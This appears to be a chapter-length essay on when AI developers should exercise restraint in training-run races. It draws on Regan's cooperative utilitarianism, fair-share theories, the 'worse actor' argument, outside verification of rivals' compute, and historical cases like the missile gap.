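Let *p* be Whiff's credence that Poof will push. Pushing has an expected value of 10*p*, and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 6/16, or 0.375, and Whiff does better to push when *p* is higher. If *p* is 0.6, pushing is worth 6 and not pushing is worth 2.4. If *p* is 0.3, pushing is worth 3 and not pushing is worth 4.2. The threshold is below one half because the outcome when both push is worth more than the outcome when neither does.

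Regan uses the case against act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each acts rightly on this view, because pushing alone would reduce the total from 6 to 0. Yet together they produce 4 less than they could have. They would also have acted rightly if both had pushed, so the theory does not favour the better pattern over the worse one.

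Some act-utilitarians reply that two sensible, well-meaning people would obviously both push. Regan agrees that they should, but denies that act-utilitarianism is what makes it obvious. He is discussing fact-relative duty, which doesn't depend on what Whiff reasonably expects. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, Whiff ought not to push either.

The difficulty remains even if duty depends on evidence. Suppose each has good grounds for a credence of only 0.3 that the other will push. Neither ought to push, so neither does, and each then learns that his pessimism was correct. Considered individually, each acted rightly on both the evidence and the facts. Yet if each had started with a credence of 0.4, both would have pushed and reached the better outcome.

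Rivals with separate interests can face the same problem. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if and only if it is confident enough that the other will hold back too. Two developers in that position could both go ahead with large training runs that neither wanted, and each run would be justified by an accurate prediction that the other developer would go ahead.

### Regan's cooperative utilitarianism

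Regan's solution is to include in the duty itself the way people decide. On his theory, cooperative utilitarianism, each person ought to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences, given what everyone else will do. He sets out five steps:

1. Be ready to take part in a joint effort.
2. Work out who else is willing, understands the situation and can recognise the other willing people.
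3. Work out how the rest will behave.
4. Find the best plan for the willing group, given that behaviour.
5. Do your part in it.

If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps, they both push. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff must still be ready to, but he is right not to push once he recognises that Poof won't. Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang's example of a lifeboat that needs a crew of two, where a lone volunteer can only stand and wait. Two selfish people who both refuse to push can satisfy act-utilitarianism, but they don't meet the first requirement of Regan's theory.

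The case is harder when both are willing but each mistakes the other for someone who isn't. Regan sees that his theory would lose its advantage if it allowed them to act on that mistake. He therefore requires the cooperators to identify one another correctly, and adds rounds of checking in which each drops anyone who has made a mistake. Two willing people who misjudge each other therefore both fail to satisfy the theory, even if neither is to blame.

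The theory requires true beliefs about other people but doesn't explain how to get them. Regan admits that nobody could carry out the full procedure in most real cases. He suggests a simpler one, in which people identify the others who seem willing to cooperate, trust them to do the same, and act on the best plan they can find. Developers who are unsure about their rivals would still have to start by estimating which ones are willing.

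Regan also concedes that the theory is sometimes impossible to follow. Suppose Whiff acts first, and Poof will be willing to cooperate if Whiff believes he is unwilling, but unwilling if Whiff believes he is willing. Whatever Whiff believes will then be false. Regan regards such cases as rare and pathological. They seem less unusual among competitors, since a rival might hold back while it thinks others distrust it and race once it learns that they have relaxed.

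Even willing parties may not know which joint plan to follow. Regan gives a case with two plans worth 3 each and a third, easily recognised plan worth 2. If the parties can't communicate and nothing distinguishes the two better plans, trying for one of them succeeds half the time and is worth 1.5 on average, so they do better to choose the third. Developers that can't discuss the ideal limit may likewise do better with a familiar figure, such as 10^26 FLOP, than with a better limit that only one of them would think of.

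Regan's theory also differs from its competitors in taking as given only the behaviour of people who won't cooperate. An act-utilitarian takes everyone else's behaviour as given, while someone who follows the rule that would be best if everybody followed it may ignore what others actually do. A developer following Regan could not treat every rival's training run as fixed before asking which rivals would stop if others did.

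### Excuses, fair shares and slack

Philosophers have variously argued that a person's own duty shrinks, stays the same or grows when others fail to do their part. These views have different implications when the failure is only suspected.

On the first answer, the failure of others can be an excuse. In *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012), Robert Goodin argues that when a task needs several people, the unwillingness of the others can excuse you only if you would have done your part had they been willing to do theirs. Your own unwillingness doesn't excuse you from a duty, so people who are all unwilling can't excuse one another. Two developers that both wanted to race all along, for example, can't each cite the other's racing as an excuse.

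A developer that only suspects its rival is unwilling to show restraint has a weaker excuse than one that knows. The rival may be willing, so the developer can't yet say that the rival's unwillingness prevented joint restraint. It can say that acting alone was too risky, but only for as long as the evidence supports that. In either case, it has to show what it would have done had the rival cooperated. A plan to stop, with a date and a stated condition, would help show that it would have stopped, while an order for chips that made sense only if the agreement failed would suggest the opposite.

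The second answer is that each person owes a fair share and no more. Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, proposes that a duty to promote good should not become more demanding as people expect less compliance from others. Each person should do the most good they can, but need not give up more than they would have to if everyone complied. Suppose ten equally wealthy people ought to raise £1,000 for a village's medicine. If the fair share is £100, it stays at £100 even when five people give nothing.

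In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy argues that the real fault of utilitarianism is that it is unfair to those who comply, not that it asks too much, as people often object. He says the unfairness disappears if people understand beneficence as a collective responsibility. His condition is that a principle should not demand more of a person as the *expected* compliance of others falls, so merely suspecting that others won't comply does not raise the limit on what one owes. A donor who would owe £100 if everyone gave still owes at most £100 after beginning to doubt the others.

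But the donor may need to know what the others will do before deciding how to use that £100. If the supplier sells the medicine only in £1,000 batches, £100 alone buys nothing. In Regan's case, doing one's share can't simply mean pushing, because pushing alone lowers the value of the outcome from 6 to 0. Murphy's principle limits how much a person must sacrifice, but it doesn't settle whether restraint by one party would do any good.

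The third answer is that those willing to contribute must also cover the shares of those who don't. Suppose five donors give nothing and the other five can easily afford £200 each. The village still needs the medicine, so a utilitarian would require the extra £100 from each of them unless it could do more good elsewhere. When donors only suspect that someone won't contribute, the utilitarian multiplies the possible shortfall by its probability. A 40% chance that one donor will not pay £100 creates an expected shortfall of £40, and the others might keep money in reserve until they know whether that donor has paid.

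Doing other people's share can reward them for not doing it, because they learn that someone else will. But refusing to do it leaves the villagers to suffer the harm, though they did nothing wrong. The case for doing more than one's share is therefore strongest when the harm is serious and the extra burden is small.

It is often unclear how one developer could make up for a rival's failure to limit its training runs. If a rival trains a dangerous model with 10^27 FLOP, a developer doesn't make that model safer by cutting its own run from 10^26 to 10^25. It can instead pay more towards monitoring, or do more of the research that would protect people from the rival's model. Murphy's limit is easier to apply to these contributions than to restraint, because several parties can share their cost.

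### "If we do not build it, a worse actor will"

Developers can use doubts about a rival as a reason to go ahead. The replacement argument is that if they hold back, someone less careful will build the dangerous model instead. Bernard Williams describes a case of this kind in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism*. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples about it and would pursue the research with more zeal.

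A utilitarian seems bound to tell George to accept. Williams objects to the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. A utilitarian can reply that George's clean conscience does little for the people the weapons kill. Even if the utilitarian is right, the case stipulates a lot. The other chemist will certainly take the job if George declines, he will do it more dangerously, and there is only one job, so George keeps him out by accepting.

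A developer needs similar facts about its rival, because whether building reduces the risk depends on how likely the rival is to build. Suppose a careful developer's run has a 3% chance of causing a disaster, a careless rival's run has a 5% chance, and only one of them can build. If the rival will certainly build if the developer doesn't, building cuts the risk from 5% to 3%. But if there is a 60% chance that the rival would hold back too, the risk from waiting is only 0.4 × 5%, or 2%, and building raises it to 3%. With these figures, the developer can justify building as a way to reduce the risk only if it is more than 60% sure that the rival would otherwise build.

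In practice, one developer's training run rarely prevents a rival's. If the rival will build regardless of what the developer does, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 7.9% when both build and 5% when the rival builds alone. To justify its own run, the developer has to show that its model would do enough good to offset the added risk, perhaps by helping people defend themselves or by leading the rival to take more care.

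The argument depends on what the rival would do if the developer held back. Evidence that the rival is training now does not fully establish this, since a rival that is training only because it expects the developer to train might stop.

These conditions can hold for one developer, but the argument is self-defeating if every developer relies on it. If five developers are ready to build, all but the least careful can truthfully say that a less careful rival is ready too. The least careful may also believe this, since companies are poor judges of their own care. If all five go ahead for this reason, each training run becomes part of the evidence the others cite.

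Regan discusses a benefit that requires at least sixty out of a hundred people to take part. If eighty take part, each can truthfully say that the others would have produced the benefit without him, although it plainly depends on what they do together. Likewise, if any one of five dangerous models would be enough to cause a disaster, each developer can say that holding back alone would not have prevented it.

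The total difference an act would make is a better guide to what to do than the agent's share of the outcome, provided the agent has first asked which other people's choices are really fixed. Regan argues that dividing consequences into shares, as we would by assigning each developer a fifth of the harm, gives bad guidance. Suppose a project worth 50 needs sixty people and already has fifty-nine, while Jones, the possible sixtieth, could produce 1 by working alone. His share of the project would be 50/60, which is less than 1, so if he went by that share he would work alone, and the group would lose the full 50 for a gain of 1.

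The replacement argument may be sound for a developer whose rival would build regardless, is more reckless, and would be displaced or made safer by the developer's run. But when two developers would each stop if the other did, they create the race they cite as justification by acting on the argument. Developers in either situation could offer the argument sincerely, so their sincerity doesn't show which situation they are in.

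### Duties that remain when restraint lapses

When doubt about a rival releases a developer from holding back, the developer still has reason to reduce that doubt. It can begin by signalling that it is willing to hold back if others do. Hobbes's inward duty would be empty if privately wishing for peace could satisfy it, and Regan's first step requires real readiness to act. Regan quotes Strang's remark that "the least a man can do is offer and hold himself ready".

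A signal of willingness to hold back may be worthless, because a developer that intended to race could make the same announcement. Hobbes thought promises were too weak to restrain ambition and greed unless people feared some power that could enforce them. An honest signal can also be dangerous if a rival that wants to win concludes that it can safely speed up. A conditional offer, such as "We will stay below 10^26 FLOP for as long as you do," reduces this risk because it shows willingness without promising to wait alone.

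A duty of assurance goes further and requires the developer to give others good evidence that it will do its part. In Regan's case, if Poof's credence that Whiff will push is 0.3, Whiff needn't make him certain, because evidence that raises it to 0.4 is enough to change what Poof ought to do. But evidence that raises it from 0.1 to 0.3 doesn't change what Poof ought to do unless further evidence follows. If Whiff is bluffing and leads Poof to push alone, the outcome is 0, which is worse than if Whiff had said nothing. So only those who really will do their part owe assurance.

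Goodin's work suggests an objection to such a duty. In an abstract for a Stockholm philosophy colloquium, Goodin denies that people have any general duty to help others do their duty, but holds that they arguably have a duty to *let* others do it. On this view, a developer may have no duty to make its rival's restraint easier, but it would do wrong if it spread false rumours of a huge training run and so led a willing rival to abandon its restraint. Goodin thinks the duty to let others do theirs is owed mainly to the people whom their duty protects. Here, that is the public at risk from the models, so the developer couldn't excuse its bluff by pointing out that the rival is only a competitor.

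An act-utilitarian would accept a broader duty because, as Regan notes, act-utilitarianism requires people to influence others for the better whenever they can. Even without utilitarianism, when an act works only if someone else joins in, giving that person grounds for confidence is arguably part of one's own share. Whiff can't do his part in getting to 10 if he leaves Poof with every reason not to push. This argument seems right where silence would cause joint restraint to fail, but it doesn't show that a developer must reveal everything a rival would like to know.

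The developer should also help build ways to check what everyone is doing. Hobbes says that people remain as far from peace as ever unless they let an arbitrator settle both whether someone did an act and whether it was lawful. Nobody is fit to judge his own case, he argues, and when two parties give conflicting accounts of the facts, the judge must rely on other witnesses. Similarly, a developer that says it cannot trust its rival's reports should be willing to let an independent inspector test its own, because refusing would help maintain the uncertainty it uses as an excuse.

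Willing developers may reasonably object to paying for a system that also protects those who contributed nothing. Murphy's principle suggests a limit to what each must spend, although a small group might agree to spend more if there would otherwise be no checking. Inspectors may also expose secrets that an unwilling rival could exploit, so a duty to support checking doesn't require a developer to accept whatever inspection terms are proposed.

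In Regan's two-button case, checking is enough. Once Whiff and Poof are confident in each other, neither gains by changing course, so no one needs to threaten them. Hobbes would say that checking isn't enough because agreements without force behind them are only words, but that is too pessimistic here. Checking alone would fail if a developer would profit most by racing against a rival that it knows to be holding back. It could use reliable inspections to learn exactly when to race, unless breaking the agreement also carried a penalty.

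## Estimating what rivals are doing from the outside

Developers and governments can learn a lot about a rival's computing without its permission. They can buy satellite photographs, read building permits, follow chip sales and talk to former employees. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* uses an arms-control term, "national technical means", for methods that need little or no access. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use such means and forbade the other to interfere with them. No treaty gives AI monitoring the same protection.

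All these methods are much better at finding a data centre than at revealing what its chips compute.

### Satellite images and permits

AI chips give off so much heat that most modern AI data centres need large cooling equipment outside the building. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of sites, its researchers look for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. When they read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

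The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of a site's size. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Most estimates are less precise. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious fans outside.

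A good satellite image can show that a site is running. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists a building at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia as operational, partly because coloured traces in the image show that some of its cooling fans were moving. But moving fans don't show what the chips are computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates the Omaha site's power and chips and names Google as their owner, but marks Google DeepMind's use of them as "speculative".

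Satellite images can also be too infrequent. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch's data, points out that passes in June and November don't reveal what happened in August. A 29-day training run could start and finish between them.

Permits can provide evidence of what a company plans to build. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings. The application can give rivals many months' warning of new capacity. But companies change their plans, many local governments don't publish permits, and the largest sites increasingly install less backup power than they use at their peak. An air-quality permit also doesn't show which models the site will train.

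### Power records

A data centre uses a lot of electricity day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Electricity records can therefore reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary building from above.

However, other customers use power in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* puts the load of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW. It cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which probably misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some using up to 500 MW, and smelters, chip factories and paper mills run around the clock. A steady 10 MW load is therefore a reason to look more closely at a building, but it doesn't show that the building trains AI.

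Getting power records also requires the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government is unlikely to allow. An owner that generates its own electricity won't appear in them.

### Chip sales and ownership

Another approach is to count the chips and work out who has them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports to estimate how many chips each designer has delivered. For most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Some delivered chips are not yet installed, so sales figures can overstate what a rival can use today.

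Epoch then assigns the chips to owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to named companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese owners held about 1.1 million, and smaller companies and unknown buyers held 3.4 million. The paper calls these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5% of its total.

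These counts go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's ownership analysis, which runs to the end of 2025, found that five American companies then owned 71% of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if a hidden cluster contains only chips with no known owner, but a company could put chips it bought openly in a building nobody knows about.

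Data on who owns AI chips also doesn't show who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A rival could therefore start a large run on rented chips without changing the ownership figures.

Smuggling makes estimates of China's AI compute less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the high estimate is right, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. Even the low estimate is 29 times the capacity needed for a 10^26 FLOP run lasting 289 days, though nothing suggests that all these chips are in one place. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat their figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds because so little information is public. ChinaTalk's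 *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without better information, including checks on cloud customers' identities.

Outsiders can count chips more easily than they can find them. Koopmanschap and Barten say Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's chips, but that figure is out of date and matches Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered just 13 American sites. Epoch's *AI data centers* put the share at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and by 3 December Epoch's estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, although Epoch's customs-based estimates suggest that about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China. Even if Epoch located 99% of 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1% could fill 20 sites of 10,000 each.

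### Hiring, informants and intelligence

A large run also needs people who know how to do it. Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence service to notice if many of them changed jobs at once or stopped publishing.

During the Second World War, physicists used public academic records to judge whether other countries were working on an atomic bomb. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist on the British bomb project, checked the lecture lists of German universities and found most of his former colleagues teaching their usual courses, which suggested that Germany had no crash programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded, correctly, that they were working on it in secret. A lack of publications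 is much more informative when the rival used to publish.

Hiring shows that a company is preparing for something, but the same engineers could be working on products. Hiring may also become a less useful signal as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher points out that software is easy to copy and much harder to track than people.

Informants can reveal things that photographs can't, such as the purpose of a training run and whether the people in charge intend to stop. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Foreign informants might also need asylum for themselves and their families. But informants can be mistaken, and some lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a defector known as Curveball invented an account of mobile biological weapons laboratories,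 and the US government used it to argue for war.

Intelligence services can also intercept communications or place sensors near a suspected site. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that internet traffic would reveal much about a training run, because the heavy traffic passes between chips inside the building and an operator can disconnect the cluster from outside networks. Sensors that detect vibration from cooling machinery could help confirm an underground site, but only after someone has worked out where to put them. Intelligence services keep their actual capabilities secret, so public estimates of them may be too pessimistic.

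### How small a site can escape notice

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner isn't trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. They think nobody can rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

The table combines their description of cooling equipment with the running times from the earlier calculation, at 40% utilisation.

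| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a small building | 3 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 289 days | 79 years |

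With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a single site too small to find is also too small to break the limit in a reasonable time. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents could break it in a month, and its cooling equipment would look like a hotel's. A limit low enough to cover less capable models may therefore be impossible to police from outside. (A rival could also divide a larger run among several small sites.)

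The estimate that detection works down to 10 MW rests on one open-source study, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which tested a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program detected every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Four sites are too few to show that small data centres can't be detected. A program that found half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten say that more effort might find smaller data centres. They don't report how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centres. In a search of a whole country, even a low false-alarm rate could produce thousands of buildings to check. A test on sites that researchers already knew about can't show how well the program finds sites whose owners have tried to hide them.

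The 10 MW limit will also allow more computing as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the site 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or fewer than 500 per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates nearly 1,200 per megawatt at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest of the 99 sites in its database. Its projection for Google's Omaha site in 2028 implies about 2,300 per megawatt. At that density, a site just under 10 MW would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about four months.

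### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is holding back, and it pays for a search that has a 70% chance of finding a hidden run if one exists. Assume for now that the search never reports a run that doesn't exist.

In 100 cases like this one, the rival is holding back in 60, and the search finds nothing in any of them. In the other 40, the rival has a hidden run, and the search misses 12. So the search finds nothing in 72 cases, and the rival is holding back in 60 of those. The developer's credence that the rival is holding back should therefore rise to 60/72, or 0.83. If the search would find a hidden run only half the time, it would miss 20, and the developer's credence should rise only to 60/80, or 0.75.

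| Chance the search would find a hidden run | Credence that the rival is holding back, after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.94 |

False positives matter most when the search reports a run. If the search wrongly reported a run in 10% of the cases where the rival was holding back, finding nothing would still raise the credence that the rival was holding back to 0.82, but a reported run would no longer be conclusive. In 100 cases, the search would correctly report 28 hidden runs and report 6 that didn't exist, so a reported run would leave an 18% chance that the rival was holding back.

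The calculation also assumes that any training by the rival is at a hidden site. This is doubtful for a large developer, which could do the run in a data centre that everyone can see. Suppose that of the 40 cases in which the rival is training, 25 are at known sites and 15 at hidden ones. A search that finds hidden sites 70% of the time would miss all 25 cases at known sites and, on average, 4.5 of those at hidden ones. Finding nothing would then raise the credence that the rival is not training only to 60/89.5, or 0.67. Raising it further would require evidence of what is happening inside the known sites.

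A second search helps only if it could find what the first one missed. Suppose each search has a 70% chance of finding a hidden site if one exists, and the credence that there is no such site is 0.83 after the first search finds nothing. If a second, independent search also finds nothing, the credence rises to 0.94. But if the first search would miss 30% of sites because they are too small to recognise from above, more satellite images would miss the same sites, and the credence should stay at 0.83. Money for a second search is usually better spent on a different kind of evidence, such as power records or informants.

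A rival that knows how others are searching for its sites can change what it builds to avoid detection. If it learns that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW, it has a reason to build smaller ones, and the search's chance of success might fall from 70% to 20%. The developer should base its estimate on how well the search would work against a rival that is trying to evade it.

### The German bomb that did not exist

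The Allied atomic bomb project began with a reasonable fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The halt suggested a weapons program, but Germany could have had other reasons for keeping the uranium.

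Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, disliked the idea of building an atomic bomb. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he explained that he persuaded himself to help because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using one. He joined the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944.

In 1942 the German army concluded that its scientists couldn't produce a bomb in time to affect the war, and Germany's nuclear programme continued as a modest effort to build a reactor. By early 1944, British intelligence officers largely doubted that a serious German bomb programme existed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, was harder to persuade. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he says that until the Americans had positive knowledge to the contrary, they had to assume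 that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of their government and industry.

In November 1944 an Allied mission searching for German nuclear research found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to making one. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned the attempt, he decided he no longer had a reason to be at Los Alamos and asked to leave. The authorities asked him not to tell his colleagues why. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was true but wasn't the reason he had given them.

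Rotblat left on Christmas Eve, and is the only scientist known to have quit the project for this reason. He said that some of those who stayed wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan or feared that leaving would harm their careers. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

The Allies had good grounds for starting the atomic bomb project, given what they knew from 1939 to 1941. Some of their later reasons for continuing may also have been good, but they were not the reason Rotblat joined. A developer that starts a large training run because of a rival may likewise have staff, contracts and new reasons to continue by the time it learns that the rival has stopped. If it records its original reason and sets a date to check whether that reason still holds, it will at least have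 to defend the new reasons openly.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. The figure was for what Soviet industry could build, but people easily took it for a forecast of what the Soviets would build.

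From 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union and found no missile bases beyond the known test site. Analysts disagreed about what this meant because the planes had covered only part of the country, and the Air Force argued that the missiles could be somewhere else. The Air Force also produced false positives. According to Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), its analysts identified grain silos, a medieval tower and a Crimean War memorial as possible disguised missile sites.

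A partial search that finds nothing can still be strong evidence against a large force. If photographs cover a random 20% of the places where bases might be, they will miss a single base 80% of the time, all of ten independently placed bases about 11% of the time, and all of fifty almost never. So finding nothing should have been strong evidence against hundreds of widely spread missiles, even though it couldn't rule out a few. For the same reason, a partial search for data centres is more informative about whether a rival has a national programme with dozens of sites than about whether it has one secret building.

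Satellites settled the question of how many Soviet missile launchers could hit the United States. The first successful mission of Corona, the American photographic satellite programme, covered more Soviet territory in August 1960 than all the U-2 flights together. In September 1961 the American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Strategic Air Command's headquarters had put the number at about 1,000 a month earlier, and says the true number was four.

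The missile gap had been in America's favour, but the United States kept expanding its force and settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

### Who gains from the worst case

The missile gap was useful to many who believed in it. The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, and aircraft companies wanted to build them. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Even Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the exaggeration by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped to frighten the Americans without paying for the weapons. The intelligence staffs of the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave much lower estimates.

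Analysts can exaggerate a threat without lying. An analyst who misses a real threat may be responsible for a disaster, while one who exaggerates it is rarely blamed, since people can always say that the precautions worked. Secrecy also makes exaggeration harder to correct. President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the missile gap, but he couldn't publish the U-2 photographs that supported him without revealing the flights.

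The worst case can also become impossible to disprove. If analysts treat every failed search as a sign that the rival is hiding its work well, they are assuming that the search had no chance of success, in which case it wasn't worth paying for. An analyst who starts with zero credence that the rival is holding back will stay at zero however many searches find nothing, because Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the new evidence. Starting at 0.20 is pessimistic but still allows learning. If a search with a 70% chance of detecting the rival's work finds nothing, the credence rises to 0.45.

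Groves's assumption is easier to defend as a rule for planning than as an estimate. If a German bomb would have been catastrophic, even a small chance of one could justify great expense. But the severity of a danger is not evidence that it exists. A developer counts the same fear twice if its analysts lower their credence that a rival has no hidden run from 0.60 to 0.30 because such a run would be terrible, and its board then gives extra weight to that outcome when deciding what to do.

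The people most likely to know about a rival's training runs often stand to gain from a particular answer. A developer that wants to start a run benefits if its board believes the rival is ahead, and a chip company that wants to sell abroad benefits if officials believe smuggling is rare. Their evidence may still be good and should not be ignored, but a board can reduce the problem by asking a second group with no stake in the run to make its own estimate. Before anyone searches for a hidden run, both groups should write down how likely the search is to find one if it exists and how far finding nothing would change their minds. An empty search is much harder to explain away if a group has already committed, for example, to raising its credence that there is no hidden run to 0.83.

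## Calculating when restraint is the better choice

A developer deciding whether to go ahead with a large training run may think it 60% likely that its only rival is holding back. Whether the developer should also hold back depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. The table gives each outcome a value for the developer. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
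|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 80 | 10 |
| Developer goes ahead | 70 | 40 |

Joint restraint is best because it gives both companies time to make their models safer. If the developer goes ahead alone, it gains a lead but loses most of that time. If it holds back alone, it loses its position and the rival builds the dangerous model anyway.

Let *p* be the probability the developer assigns to the rival holding back. Holding back has an expected value of 80*p* + 10(1 − *p*), and going ahead has an expected value of 70*p* + 40(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only when *p* is above 0.75. When *p* is 0.60, holding back is worth 52 and going ahead is worth 58, so a developer with only these two options should go ahead even though it thinks the rival is probably holding back.

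The same steps work for any values. Call the value of joint restraint *a*, of going ahead alone *b*, of holding back alone *c*, and of both going ahead *d*. If *a* is greater than *b* and *d* is greater than *c*, holding back is better when

*p* > (*d* − *c*) / [(*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*)].

Here *a* − *b* is what the developer loses by going ahead when the rival is holding back, and *d* − *c* is what it loses by holding back when the rival is going ahead. In the example these losses are 10 and 30. Only their ratio matters, so a board that can't agree on all four numbers can still find the threshold if it agrees on how the two losses compare. If its members agree that waiting alone is about three times as bad as breaking a joint restraint, the threshold is 0.75. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if waiting alone is nine times as bad, it is 0.9.

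The value of 10 for waiting alone is an average over things the developer doesn't know, such as what the rival would do with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a version of this problem, in which one state privately knows whether it would use a decisive AI advantage to violate another's sovereignty. Suppose waiting alone is worth −20 if the rival would abuse its lead and 40 if it wouldn't. The average is 10 if the chance of abuse is 50%. Lowering that chance to 20% raises the average to 28 and lowers the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.55. A developer with a credence of 0.60 should then prefer holding back to going ahead, even though it has learned nothing about whether the rival is training.

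The formula also works only if the developer's choice doesn't affect the rival's. If the rival is watching, the developer needs two credences, one for each of its own choices. Suppose the rival would hold back with probability 0.7 if the developer did, but 0.3 if the developer went ahead. Holding back is then worth 59 and going ahead is worth 49, so restraint is the better choice even though neither credence reaches 0.75.

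### When the same doubt argues the other way

Changing one or two of the four values can make beliefs about the rival irrelevant, or reverse their effect.

| Situation | Both hold back | Only the rival holds back | Only the developer holds back | Both go ahead | Holding back is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 80 | 70 | 10 | 40 | Above 0.75 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 80 | 90 | 10 | 40 | Never |
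| Chicken | 80 | 90 | 40 | 10 | Below 0.75 |
| Restraint always better | 80 | 70 | 40 | 10 | Always |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by going ahead with a large training run whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a race. Learning that its rival is holding back therefore gives a developer no reason to do the same. Restraint becomes the better choice only if the payoffs change, for example through a fine for going ahead.

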